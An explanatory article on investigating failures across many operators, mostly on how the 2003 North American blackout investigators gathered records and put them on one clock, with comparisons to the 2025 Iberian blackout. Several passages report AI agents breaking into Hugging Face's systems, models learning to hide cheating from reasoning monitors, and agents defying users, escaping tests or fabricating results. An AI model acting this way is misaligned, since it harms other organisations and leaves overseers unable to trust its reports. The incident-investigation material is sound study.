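# Investigating failures that span many independent operators, from power grids to AI agents

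## Why is a failure across many operators hard to investigate?

Some failures pass through equipment or software that many separate organisations run. A fault on one company's power line can black out a city that another company supplies, and an AI program working for one firm can break into another firm's computers. Each of these organisations is an operator, meaning that it runs part of a connected system and keeps its own records of that part. To find out what happened, someone has to combine the records from every operator into a single ordered list, called the sequence of events. An investigation that draws on the records and staff of several operators is called a joint inquiry.

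AI companies have very little practice at joint inquiries, which governments and electricity companies have been conducting for decades. On 14 August 2003 a blackout struck parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with an estimated 50 million people. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). On 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. This was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage network companies. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

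### One machine, thousands of companies

The Task Force described the North American grid as one large, interconnected machine. Power stations generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise it to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for long-distance lines so that less energy is lost as heat. Other transformers lower the voltage again near users. In 2004 nearly 3,500 utility organisations shared this machine with independent owners of power stations.

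Physics ties these companies together. Generation has to match demand at every instant, or the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its standard value, 60 cycles a second in North America. Current also spreads over every available path, regardless of contracts or company boundaries. Each path's share is inversely proportional to its impedance, or opposition to alternating current, so a path with half the impedance carries twice the power.

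Suppose three identical power lines each bring 300 megawatts into a city, and each can safely carry 400. If one line fails, the other two must carry 450 each. The overloaded lines heat up, stretch and sag, and one of them touches a tree and short-circuits. A protective relay, which measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they leave a set range, then disconnects that line to protect the equipment. Engineers say the line has "tripped". The last line now carries all 900 megawatts and soon trips too. The city loses power even though every relay did what its owner set it to do. This kind of failure, in which each loss overloads or misleads other parts and causes further losses, is called a cascade. The three lines could easily belong to three different companies.

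Utilities plan against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires a company to run its part of the grid so that the loss of any single line or generator leaves the rest within limits. After a loss, the company has at most 30 minutes to get back to a state that can withstand another. The city in the example was already violating the criterion before anything failed, because its three lines should have carried no more than 800 megawatts in total.

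People supervise the grid in layers. In 2003 North America had about 140 control areas, each with a control room where staff balanced generation and demand around the clock. Above them, 18 reliability coordinators monitored wider regions and coordinated the response to emergencies. Some boundaries between coordinators were complicated. In the Midwest, the coordinator MISO oversaw 37 control areas and its neighbour PJM oversaw nine, and MISO's areas met PJM's at 18 points. In Europe, a company that runs a high-voltage network, such as Red Eléctrica in Spain, is called a transmission system operator (TSO). Other companies distribute the power locally at lower voltages, and others own the power stations.

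### One task, several companies

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates an agent into parts that can each go wrong: the model, the tools and the scaffolding. The tools may include a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. The scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles the model's instructions, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. Each request, such as one to run a command or open a page, is a tool call.

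Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A transcript records one agent's run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Investigators can use it in roughly the way they use relay logs and taped control-room calls on a grid, and it also gives stated reasons for the agent's actions. Those reasons need some caution. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour.

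In an invented case, a retailer uses an agent to reorder stock, and one night the agent buys ten thousand umbrellas instead of one thousand. A developer trained the model, and the retailer, which put it to work, is the deployer. The agent runs on a cloud company's machines, gets delivery prices from a shipping firm's service and settles the order with the umbrella supplier's sales agent. The retailer's transcript shows the purchase, but the cause may be a change the developer made to the model that week, a garbled reply from the shipping service, or something odd in the supplier's agent, whose transcript the retailer has never seen.

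Legal writers describe much the same problem when they discuss responsibility. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single entity controls the whole chain, so placing every duty on one party would make it answer for matters outside its knowledge. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. This point matters most to an investigator, because the company that knows the model best may know little about the circumstances in which it failed.

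One company sometimes fills several roles, which shortens the list of organisations an investigator has to ask. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. But the links between agents are less fixed than those in a grid. The high-voltage lines between two utilities appear on a map long before anything goes wrong, whereas an agent can create a new link in the middle of a task by calling a service that nobody had listed.

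### Partial views, different clocks and withheld records

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only what it manages directly. The same is true of a power grid. The experts who investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal wrote that some events had happened in parts of the system that the transmission system operator could not fully observe, so they had to estimate how much imbalance the loss of certain power plants had caused. They also warned that their list of events may be missing some disconnections. WattClarity, an Australian electricity-market site, reproduces both statements in *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

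In the July 2026 incident, information was split more sharply between companies. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that it had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not compare stolen credentials until 20 July, when they found that they were probably each seeing part of the same incident.

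Even complete records can mislead if the clocks used to time them disagree. A time stamp is the time that a device or program attaches to a record, and a clock offset is the difference between two clocks' readings at the same moment. Suppose company A's log shows a line tripping at 16:09:05 and company B's log shows a generator tripping at 16:09:07. The loss of the line looks like the cause because it seems to have come first. But if B's clock is three seconds ahead of A's, the generator tripped at 16:09:04 by A's clock, one second before the line. The loss of the line then can't have caused the generator to trip, though the loss of the generator may have caused the line to trip.

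Errors of that size would have put the events of August 2003 in the wrong order. The Task Force counted more than 800 events, mostly between 16:06 and 16:12, an average of more than one a second. It found that companies time-stamped their data in different ways and that some of the time stamps did not match the US national standard clock.

Computer records can have timing problems too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied the agents behind the Hugging Face attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts gave times in UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the common reference for clocks), but METR's charts of messages between agents used reconstructed times, and METR warned of some small error. The agents produced over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds, all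 inside one company's systems. An inquiry that also used Hugging Face's logs would have to reconcile those times with a second company's clocks.

Investigators can also struggle to obtain records that exist. A month after the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E wrote to the Spanish energy minister that distributors and generating companies were reluctant to share data and cited legal duties of confidentiality (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). ENTSO-E promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use it only for the investigation. The companies also had money at stake. *The power outage leads to battle over transparency*, from the Catalan newspaper Ara, covers both the dispute over data and multi-million claims. An outsider cannot tell how much the fear of being sued added to the companies' reluctance. Spain in English's *Spain’s energy minister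 urges power firms to make last year’s blackout information* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the minister was still urging them to disclose all the data they held.

AI companies also worry about liability, and they have other reasons to withhold transcripts. A transcript may contain a user's private requests and browsing history, and it may reveal how the developer trained the model. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. (METR says that, except where its text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.) Public databases of AI incidents receive even less information. Ezell and colleagues observe that reporting to them is voluntary and that entries usually omit the chain of thought, which would often explain how an attack on an agent succeeded.

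Operators may withhold information for security reasons as well as to protect themselves. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) reports the views of 23 experts, who pointed out that an incident report can itself leak sensitive information and that attackers may target the reporting process. Attackers would have reason to steal a store of other companies' transcripts.

### Learning and blame

Operators' willingness to hand over records depends a good deal on the purpose of the inquiry. Some inquiries are meant to learn how the failure happened, and they end by assigning fixes, called corrective actions, to named organisations. Others are meant to establish who broke a duty and who should pay or face a penalty. Aviation and health care have formal reporting systems for learning, which cover both accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). But prosecutors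 can often use the same logs that engineers need to explain a failure.

Spain had both kinds of investigation at once. The European panel was there to learn, and it stated in its press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), that it did not intend to allocate liability and left that to the national authorities. Its two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian network companies that the blackout had not affected. The Spanish government ran its own investigation and finished in 49 days. When it presented the results, the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, faulted both Red Eléctrica and private generators, according to the BBC's *Spain's government blames huge blackout on grid regulator and private firms*. Yet the published report named no companies, partly to protect legal proceedings, and Aagesen acknowledged that some data were contradictory and some had never arrived, according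 to the government's own summary, La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2025). In May 2025, a generating company therefore had to weigh a request from a panel that promised not to judge it while Spain's prime minister was promising to demand accountability from the industry.

People may talk more openly and search their own files harder if an investigation is kept separate from assigning blame, but an inquiry with no penalties behind it depends on their goodwill. The 2003 Task Force partly separated the two. It issued an early timeline that explicitly did not assign fault, then devoted a chapter of its final report to the causes of the blackout and the violations of industry standards. Until then, the industry body that set those standards had relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get operators to follow them. The Task Force's most important recommendation was to make the standards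 compulsory, with penalties for violations.

The matter is still open for AI agents. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. When OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR wants inquiries aimed at learning. It has collected 44 cases of agents built by the large AI companies defying what their users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results, and it has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's staff worked at OpenAI by invitation, and METR has written that it knew its report might discourage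 other companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions but says this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

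## How did the 2003 blackout investigators collect records from so many utilities?

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected 61,800 megawatts of electrical demand, and the evidence was scattered across the region. On 19 August, the Los Angeles Times article *Millions of Paths to Blackout* described engineers starting to go through millions of bits of data stored at sites from Akron, Ohio, to Long Island.

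By then there was an official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had ordered on 15 August. The US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, and Canada's natural resources minister, Herb Dhaliwal, led it. The first of its two phases examined what had caused the blackout and why it had spread, and ended with an interim report on 19 November. The second focused mainly on recommendations, though some teams continued to analyse the cascade, and ended with the final report in April 2004.

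Three working groups of government officials and technical experts served both phases. According to *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham* (Abraham, 2003), the Electric System Working Group had to find out what had happened on the grid and why, the Nuclear Working Group examined how nuclear power stations had performed, and the Security Working Group looked for sabotage. The groups' leaders assigned the detailed work to teams of investigators.

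The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's voluntary standards, did much of the electrical work. Regional councils had investigated earlier blackouts in their own areas, and a NERC working group had then reviewed their reports. This blackout struck three regions at once, so NERC ran a central investigation, described in its *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). Cummings (2023), one of the team leaders, recalled in the retrospective *The 2003 Blackout* that NERC had only about 30 employees and assigned all of them to the investigation. More than 150 people eventually worked on the analysis.

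### Keep everything, then send it

On 17 August, three days after the blackout, NERC began by telling every reliability coordinator and control area in the affected region to keep data from 08:00 to 17:00 on the 14th. The notice covered data from relays, from fault recorders, which store detailed electrical measurements around a short circuit, and from state estimators, programs that calculate the condition of a whole network from scattered measurements. A follow-up added event logs, system maps and simplified network diagrams. Many of the companies were still dealing with power shortages and rotating blackouts that week, and keeping files took much less effort than finding, copying and explaining them. Any files deleted in the meantime could not have been recovered by a later request.

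The requests for the records themselves came on 22 and 26 August. NERC extended the period to 22:00, well after the collapse. It sent the requests to the reliability coordinators, who had to obtain the data from the control areas they oversaw, so the requests followed a chain of supervision that already existed. According to the Task Force, NERC wanted:

- logs from the computers that monitored and controlled the grid, including alarm logs
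- files from local fault recorders
- data on every line and generator that had tripped
- control-room staff's own logs and transcripts
- information on equipment that steadies voltage or automatically disconnects customers in an emergency.

The investigators also asked the immediate neighbours of the affected control areas for data. A neighbour's records can fill in for missing ones because companies at both ends of a shared line can record the same disturbance. High-speed recorders owned by Hydro One, Ontario's transmission company, captured the flow of power from Ontario into Detroit. The investigators used a recording from the Ontario side to study the stress on Detroit's generators, and tried to match events that individual companies reported to the swings in Hydro One's data.

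Some later requests went to a single company. On 15 September NERC asked FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout had begun, for its studies since 1990 on voltage, how much power it could import and the effects of losing its Davis-Besse nuclear plant. These could show what the company had known about the limits of its network before the blackout. In phase two the team that studied grid planning sent six more large requests to six control areas and reliability coordinators.

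NERC and the US Department of Energy were both collecting information, so a company could easily have answered the same question twice. The investigators told everyone that anything given to one did not have to go to the other, because it would all enter a common database. The department could legally demand information in the United States, while in Canada the Task Force relied on companies to volunteer it.

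### Twenty gigabytes and a room full of paper

NERC called the response to its requests excellent and reported that many organisations had sent more than it asked for. The investigators stored the electronic material in what they called a data warehouse at NERC's headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey. The Task Force reported that it held more than 20 gigabytes in more than 10,000 files. Cummings put it at 36 gigabytes, plus "a room full of paper". The two figures may come from different dates, since a team of six continued working for two and a half years.

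Either amount would fit on a memory stick today. Variety was probably a bigger problem than volume, because the records included phone transcripts, graphs, relay data and engineering reports from companies that had never planned to combine them. NERC installed extra computers and a relational database, which keeps records in linked tables so that an analyst can, for example, call up every event at one substation. It also assigned a team to catalogue and manage the material so that the other teams could draw on a shared set of checked data. They still had to put the time stamps on one clock, which was a large job.

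Jeff Dagle, an engineer at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), led data requests and data management for the investigation, according to the laboratory's profile, *Jeff Dagle*. In *Data Management Issues Associated with the August 14, 2003 Blackout Investigation*, Dagle (2004) describes data management for the electrical investigation, from the first response in the days after the blackout to long-term plans for improving how the industry reports outages.

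### Interviews, phone calls and trees

Logs rarely record what people in the control room believed at the time, so investigators from the Department of Energy started interviewing on 19 August, before the main request for data had gone out. They began with the organisations most involved in the early stages of the blackout and eventually covered all the affected coordinators and control areas. They interviewed engineers, computer staff and supervisors as well as control-room operators, and asked for operating procedures, load limits and emergency plans at the same time.

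The investigators also obtained transcripts of all the taped phone calls between the control rooms involved. These were particularly useful for studying FirstEnergy, whose alarm software had failed at 14:14 without anyone noticing, so its alarm log contained nothing about the two most important hours. *What every power system engineer needs to know about August 10, 1996*, a slide presentation by Dagle that also covers the 2003 blackout, lists calls FirstEnergy received from two reliability coordinators and a neighbouring utility about problems on its network. One chart in the presentation, showing voltages in northern Ohio that afternoon, includes a label for gaps in the data.

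Three of FirstEnergy's lines had failed after touching trees, and investigators visited the places where lines had short-circuited to examine both the lines and the vegetation. A fault recorder at the company's Juniper substation had captured electrical signs of tree contact on two of the three lines, so the team could compare what it saw at the sites with measurements from when the faults occurred. As a rule, NERC tried to verify each fact through several independent sources.

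Three invitation-only meetings helped the investigators find and fill gaps, and NERC had each one recorded and transcribed. At the first, on 22 August, participants went over what they knew about the blackout and what information they still needed. On 8 and 9 September, the investigators put technical questions to each company that operated in the blackout area. Only FirstEnergy, its neighbour American Electric Power and the reliability coordinators MISO and PJM joined the investigators at the last meeting, from 1 to 3 October, to check details needed for the analysis of causes. More interviews and site visits followed in October and January.

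### The power stations answered late

Investigators had the most trouble getting records from the owners of power stations. Cummings counted 531 generators that tripped, and one team had to explain why each one above a certain size had tripped. The team sent the owners an extensive request for information during phase one, but most of the answers arrived only in phase two, after the interim report was out. Many owners said little about why their generators had tripped or what conditions had been like at the plant.

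Even a reported time that looked precise could be ambiguous. A generator's protective equipment may detect a problem several seconds before the generator stops feeding power into the grid, and owners often did not make clear which moment they had reported. The team used either the owner's time or the time when a monitoring device on the grid recorded the power stopping, and matched it to other known events as well as it could. The Task Force concluded that no one may ever fully establish what happened to all the generators.

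The network companies may have responded so much better than the generators because the requests came through reliability coordinators they already dealt with every day, whereas many generators belonged to independent businesses with weaker ties to NERC. Generator owners may also have had a financial reason to withhold records, since a plant's records can reveal faults that its owner would prefer competitors and customers not to know about. The published accounts don't establish why the responses differed, but they do show that a good overall response can hide a serious gap in one group of companies.

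The investigators kept revising the official sequence of events as owners sent more data and computer simulations exposed errors in the first reports. The simulations started from a model supplied by FirstEnergy, the company at the centre of the inquiry, so the investigators had to compare the results with actual measurements from 14 August.

### Who could see the records

Everyone on the working groups and investigating teams signed a confidentiality agreement, promising to protect the data and not to make independent or premature statements to the media or the public about the inquiry's activities, findings or conclusions. The same rules applied in both phases.

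NERC later wrote a standard confidentiality agreement for such cases. Its *Blackout and Disturbance Response Procedures* (NERC, 2014) explains that investigators need access to business-sensitive information and need to talk openly among themselves. Team members may not use the information to further anyone's commercial interests. This ban matters a great deal when their usual employers buy and sell electricity in the same markets as the companies under investigation. In general, team members may share the information only with other people who have signed, unless a law or an official order requires disclosure. The agreement also covers anything the team produces from the companies' data, and these duties last for five years.

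The location of the records may also have mattered. Grid companies told the Security Working Group in interviews that they doubted governments could protect shared information from release under freedom-of-information laws. NERC was a private body, and in its 2014 procedures it describes its detailed data records as outside the US Freedom of Information Act. This gave Princeton an advantage over a government office, though that may not be why it was chosen.

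Confidentiality covered the raw records but not the findings about companies. When Abraham presented the interim report, he named FirstEnergy and MISO and said that FirstEnergy had failed to follow at least four reliability standards and MISO two. This risk of public blame makes the high response rate among network companies more striking, although those in the United States also knew that the government could demand the records.

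### Borrowed engineers

NERC's own staff could not have analysed a cascade of this size, so NERC asked the industry for volunteers. Many moved to Princeton for months and often worked seven days a week. Cummings described a "war room" with 32 engineers, their laptops and three projectors.

Volunteers from the industry had the necessary skills, but some might have had an interest in the outcome. NERC dealt with this partly by choosing a steering group, to plan and oversee the investigation, from organisations that the blackout had not directly affected. Several members worked in Texas, California, Alberta or British Columbia, whose grids are electrically separate from the eastern one apart from a few small links. NERC's *August 2003 Northeast Blackout* lists the group's scope and its members' biographies as posted on 2 September, so outsiders could check who the members were.

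The investigators soon found that they could not staff the lower levels of the investigation only with outsiders, because they needed people who knew how the affected networks were designed, protected and run. NERC called this first-hand expertise critical to producing the first sequence of events. It added experts from the affected areas and had each team reconstruct events in one area. The team leaders included employees of PJM and Hydro One, both of which had a stake in the findings. Investigators eventually listed poor coordination between PJM and MISO among the causes of the blackout.

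NERC had a stake too, since the inquiry would show whether its voluntary standards had worked. It eventually criticised its own system for monitoring compliance. The investigation also had some outside checks. The Task Force supervised it, a contractor guided the analysis of causes, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a US regulator, hired a consultancy to examine tree-trimming. These arrangements reduced the conflicts of interest but did not remove them. A stricter rule would probably have excluded many of the people who could explain what the records meant.

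### What they wanted to change

The investigators complained mainly about the quality of the data. In NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the concluding part of its technical report, they wrote that inaccurate models of generators and demand had frustrated their attempts at simulation, and that the shortage of synchronised recorders had made the sequence of events very difficult to reconstruct. Cummings summed up the equipment of the time with "Not a PMU in sight!", referring to phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current many times a second and attach satellite-synchronised time stamps.

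In *Postmortem analysis of power grid blackouts*, Dagle (2006) argued that investigators work better and faster when they already know what data sources exist and what the limits of each are. He also pointed out that a large blackout creates pressure for quick answers, even though its size and complexity call for slow, methodical work. In 2003 the investigators had to find out which records existed while ministers and the public were waiting for an explanation.

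NERC's later procedures include some of this preparation. One team is now meant to issue all data requests, receive and store the replies, and control access, partly so that companies get fewer duplicate requests. NERC also calls for standard forms that investigators can adapt to each case, and for using the experience gained with the 2003 data warehouse. Another team reviews how the investigation went and suggests improvements for the next one. NERC wants industry and government to agree on their roles at the start, and it tries not to send early questions to control-room staff who are still restoring power.

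Instruments also improved, but the industry was slower to use them. Ten years after the blackout, Dagle said in Greentech Media's *2003 blackout could smart grid save us next time* that investigators would have much better data if it happened again. He thought the industry was still at "the tip of the iceberg" in using such data.

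## How were records from different utilities put on one clock?

Once the records reached Princeton, the investigators had to merge them into a single sequence of events, which Dagle considers central to a blackout investigation. Robertson and Boston (Terry Boston had served on NERC's steering group) recall that the job took three months and that the time stamps of different control areas differed by several minutes.

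### Late stamps and wrong clocks

The Task Force published a first timeline, with provisional times, on 12 September, four weeks after the blackout. According to the trade publication NS Energy, time stamps from different areas could be inconsistent because some recording computers had a backlog or because some companies had not set their clocks to the national standard.

*System Disturbance and Blackout Analysis* (Cummings, 2023) explains that computers often stamped data when they logged it at the control centre, which could be some time after the event. The delay may be small on a normal day, but during a blackout thousands of messages arrive together and have to queue. If a computer can log ten messages a second and a hundred arrive at once, the last one gets a stamp ten seconds late.

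These errors need different corrections. A wrongly set clock stays wrong by almost the same amount all afternoon, so investigators can correct all its entries by subtracting the same offset. The delay from a backlog grows and shrinks with the queue, so investigators have to estimate it at several times or find another recording of the same event made at the substation.

NERC's first public list of events, the *Preliminary Disturbance Report* (2003), relied on information from one reliability coordinator, MISO. It gave approximate times in Eastern Standard Time, although the region was on daylight time, an hour ahead. With the hour added, some entries were close to the investigators' final times. For example, the list put the loss of the first of FirstEnergy's three big lines at 15:06, and the investigators settled on 15:05:41. Other entries look much less accurate. The list had numerous lines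 in Michigan tripping between 16:17 and 16:21, but the Task Force later found that the cascade was over by about 16:12. Hurried reporting may explain some of that gap, though bad time stamps could produce errors just as large. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* reports that companies had logged some simultaneous events as much as seven minutes apart.

### Twelve seconds

Errors of a few minutes would have done little harm if all the events had been as far apart as the early ones. FirstEnergy's three big lines failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. But the pace picked up sharply after 16:08:59, and Cummings counts thousands of separate events in a burst of about 12 seconds that began at 16:10:38. During that burst, whole regions lost their connections to each other:

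- 16:10:38.6: Cleveland and Pennsylvania
- 16:10:39.5: New York and Pennsylvania
- 16:10:41.9: Cleveland and Toledo
- 16:10:45.2: New York and New Jersey
- 16:10:48: New York and New England

Each separation forced power onto other routes or left an area short of power, so the investigators had to time the separations to within fractions of a second to get their order right.

Routine control-room measurements were too infrequent to establish the order of events, and better clocks alone would not have fixed this. T&D World's *The Pulse of the Grid* describes readings that arrived every two to four seconds and were not synchronised. The first three separations in the list would fit between two readings taken four seconds apart. The Task Force noted that Michigan's control system, which recorded power flows every two seconds, did not capture the fast swings between 16:10:36 and 16:13.

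### Chaining the clocks together

The investigators therefore depended on high-speed recorders at substations, and hardly any of these had a synchronised clock. Fortunately, the Michigan–Ontario lines had new disturbance recorders that took their time from GPS satellites, which broadcast a precise time signal. From this trusted starting point, the investigators could work outwards through the other recorders. Cummings calls the process "daisy chaining" and says it took several months of labour. Spelled out in full, the method goes like this:

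1. Convert every record to the same time zone. NERC used Eastern Daylight Time throughout its report.
2. Choose a recorder with a satellite-synchronised clock as the anchor.
3. Find a disturbance, such as a sudden change in voltage or current, that both the anchor and a nearby recorder captured. Nearby recorders are best because the disturbance reaches them at almost the same moment.
4. Subtract the anchor's time for the disturbance from the other recorder's time. The result is the clock offset.
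5. Subtract this offset from all the other times that the second recorder stamped.
6. Use the second recorder as the reference for a third, the third for a fourth, and so on.
7. State how far off each corrected time could still be.

The method needs only an event that two devices recorded, so in principle it would also work on two companies' computer logs of the same request.

Here is an invented example. Company A has a satellite-synchronised recorder, and company B has an older device with its own clock. Both capture the same jump in frequency. A's recorder puts it at 16:10:38.60 and B's device puts it at 16:10:39.30, so B's clock is 0.70 seconds fast. The investigators subtract 0.70 seconds from B's other times:

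| Event | Recorded by | Original time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency jump | A | 16:10:38.60 | 16:10:38.60 |
| Frequency jump | B | 16:10:39.30 | 16:10:38.60 |
| Line 1 trips | A | 16:10:39.50 | 16:10:39.50 |
| Line 2 trips | B | 16:10:39.90 | 16:10:39.20 |
| Transformer trips | A | 16:10:40.35 | 16:10:40.35 |
| Generator trips | B | 16:10:41.10 | 16:10:40.40 |

In the original times, line 1 trips 0.40 seconds before line 2, so an investigator might conclude that losing line 1 overloaded line 2. In the corrected times, line 2 trips 0.30 seconds before line 1, so that explanation must be wrong, and the investigator should ask whether losing line 2 overloaded line 1.

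The transformer and the generator are harder to put in order. Suppose A's times are accurate to within 0.01 seconds and B's device can misread an event's time by up to 0.05 seconds, in addition to its clock being fast. The offset comes from one reading by each device, so it could be wrong by 0.06 seconds. Each of B's other events has its own reading error of up to 0.05 seconds, which brings the total to 0.11. Comparing it with one of A's events adds another 0.01, for a worst case of 0.12 seconds. The two lines tripped 0.30 seconds apart, so their corrected order is reliable. The corrected times for the generator and the transformer are only 0.05 seconds apart, so either could have tripped first. The investigators should leave that pair unordered until they find a better recording.

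Errors also build up along a chain. If each link can add 0.06 seconds, the offset could be wrong by 0.30 seconds after five links, which would put even the order of the two lines in doubt. In 2003 the investigators repeated the process along several parallel paths, which gave them a way to catch mistakes. If a recorder appears to be 1.4 seconds fast along one path and 1.9 along another, at least one link is wrong, perhaps because someone matched two different disturbances. NERC also used its database to help reconcile conflicting time stamps.

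### Checking the order against physics

Engineers also used computer simulations to check the sequence of events. A model of the grid can calculate how much power each line was carrying at a given moment from which lines were in service. If the sequence is right, a line that tripped because of heavy load should also be heavily loaded in the model just before it tripped. Cummings presents such results for Ohio, from a simulation that 35 engineers took three months to build. In the simulation, the load on the Sammis–Star line, whose loss at 16:05:57 set off the wider cascade, starts at 52% of the line's normal rating. It reaches 100% after FirstEnergy's three big lines have failed and 121% just before Sammis–Star trips.

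This check depended on the time stamps, because the engineers had to adjust the model until its voltages and flows resembled real measurements from roughly the same moment. It also worked only up to about 16:10, while the grid still settled after each loss. For the faster events that followed, investigators needed simulations that track the swings in power from moment to moment. The Task Force warned that these events were so complex that some of its explanations might never be fully proven.

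Still, a better timeline overturned at least one explanation. About 400 megawatts of generation in Maine tripped during the blackout. At first, investigators thought it tripped because New England had separated from the rest of the eastern grid and was rebalancing its supply and demand. According to Cummings, the detailed timeline indicated that a line trip in central Michigan had accidentally set off an automatic protection scheme that shut down the generators in Maine, and that losing them had caused the separation. Michigan and Maine are hundreds of miles apart, so a company looking only at its own records would have had little chance of finding the connection.

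Cummings describes a similar reversal after a disturbance in 2007. Two large generators had been connected to the grid by a single remaining line, and the initial theory was that the generators tripped because the line did. Engineers compared the records on a common clock and found that the generators had fallen out of step with the grid first, and that the line's relays had then reacted to trouble already under way.

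### Disturbance recorders and PMUs

Fault recorders are one type of disturbance recorder. Investigators need more than one type because each records different information. A sequence-of-events recorder records when a circuit breaker opens or closes. A fault recorder samples voltage and current many times per cycle, usually for a few seconds at most, and can show what a relay was responding to. A dynamic disturbance recorder takes fewer measurements per second but runs for minutes or continuously, so it can show power swinging between regions.

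Phasor measurement units (PMUs) stamp their readings with satellite-synchronised time and, according to T&D World, take them about a hundred times faster than the older control-room systems. They also measure the phase angle, which is the position of the alternating wave within its cycle at a given instant. Two places on the same grid can have the same frequency but different phase angles, and a growing difference is a sign of stress between them. Cummings says such a difference grew between Cleveland and the core of the eastern grid for almost an hour before the fast part of the cascade. Analysis showed that disconnecting about 2,000 megawatts of demand before 16:10 could have stopped it. PMUs might therefore have helped the control rooms on the day as well as the investigators afterwards.

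Comparing angles requires much more accurate clocks than putting trips in order. At 60 cycles a second, one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by nearly 22 degrees. An error of one microsecond shifts it by only about 0.02 degrees. PMUs generally get their time from GPS, but NIST, the US institute that maintains the national standard clock, sees potential problems with relying on it. NIST has built a test system for an alternative called the Precision Time Protocol, which distributes time over a data network and can keep clocks synchronized to within a microsecond.

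*Performance of "WAMS East 1"*, a conference paper on the 2003 blackout, describes a group of utilities that were already developing a wide-area measurement system for the eastern grid and that gathered background information on the event. But there was far too little synchronised data, so the investigators still had to spend months working on time stamps.

### From a recommendation to a rule

NERC's planning standards already required companies to use recording devices in 2003, and many of the devices recorded times, but they weren't synchronised to a time standard. In Recommendation 28 of its final report, the Task Force therefore asked regulators in the United States and Canada to require GPS-synchronised recorders on every category of equipment whose data a future investigation might need. NERC and the grid companies were to work out where high-speed recorders were necessary and install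 them by the end of 2004. The Task Force also wanted NERC to set rules for recording data, and regulators to let companies recover the cost, which it described as relatively modest, through their charges.

To address the faults of 2003, the Task Force recommended that recorders stamp data at the point of observation, so that a backlog at a control centre could no longer change the recorded time. It also recommended that companies keep data from their automated systems for some minimum period.

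The rules took much longer than the Task Force had hoped. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) order *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements Reliability Standard* (2015) approved the NERC standard PRC-002-2. The standard took effect in the United States in July 2016, more than twelve years after the recommendation. In the meantime, the industry had some rules from an earlier standard that PRC-002-2 absorbed.

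The current version is PRC-002-5, whose English text appears in *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026), a filing by Québec's reliability coordinator. It requires recorders only at some locations. NERC (2023) argues that investigators can analyse a disturbance thoroughly without data from every substation. Transmission companies use a set method to choose the points that need breaker times and fault recordings, and review the choice at least every five years. Reliability coordinators decide where to require longer recordings of power swings. Their choices must include the largest conventional generators and cover at least one piece of equipment for every 3,000 megawatts of peak demand.

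Solar farms, wind farms and batteries come under a separate standard. They connect to the grid through inverters or similar power electronics, whose software largely determines how they respond to a fault. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) says that reports on several disturbances, including those known as the Blue Cut Fire, Canyon 2 Fire and Odessa events, had recommended recorders at solar and wind plants. The resulting standard, NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, or PRC-028-1, is stricter than PRC-002-5 in most respects:

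| Requirement | PRC-002-5 | PRC-028-1 (solar, wind and batteries) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock accuracy | Within 2 milliseconds of UTC | Within 1 millisecond of UTC, or 100 milliseconds for individual inverter units |
| Period for which data must be retrievable | 10 days, including the day of recording | 20 days, including the day of recording |
| Deadline for delivery after a request | 30 days | 15 days |
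| Minimum sampling rate of fault recorders | 16 samples per cycle | 64 samples per cycle |
| Minimum output rate of dynamic disturbance recorders | 30 times a second | 60 times a second |

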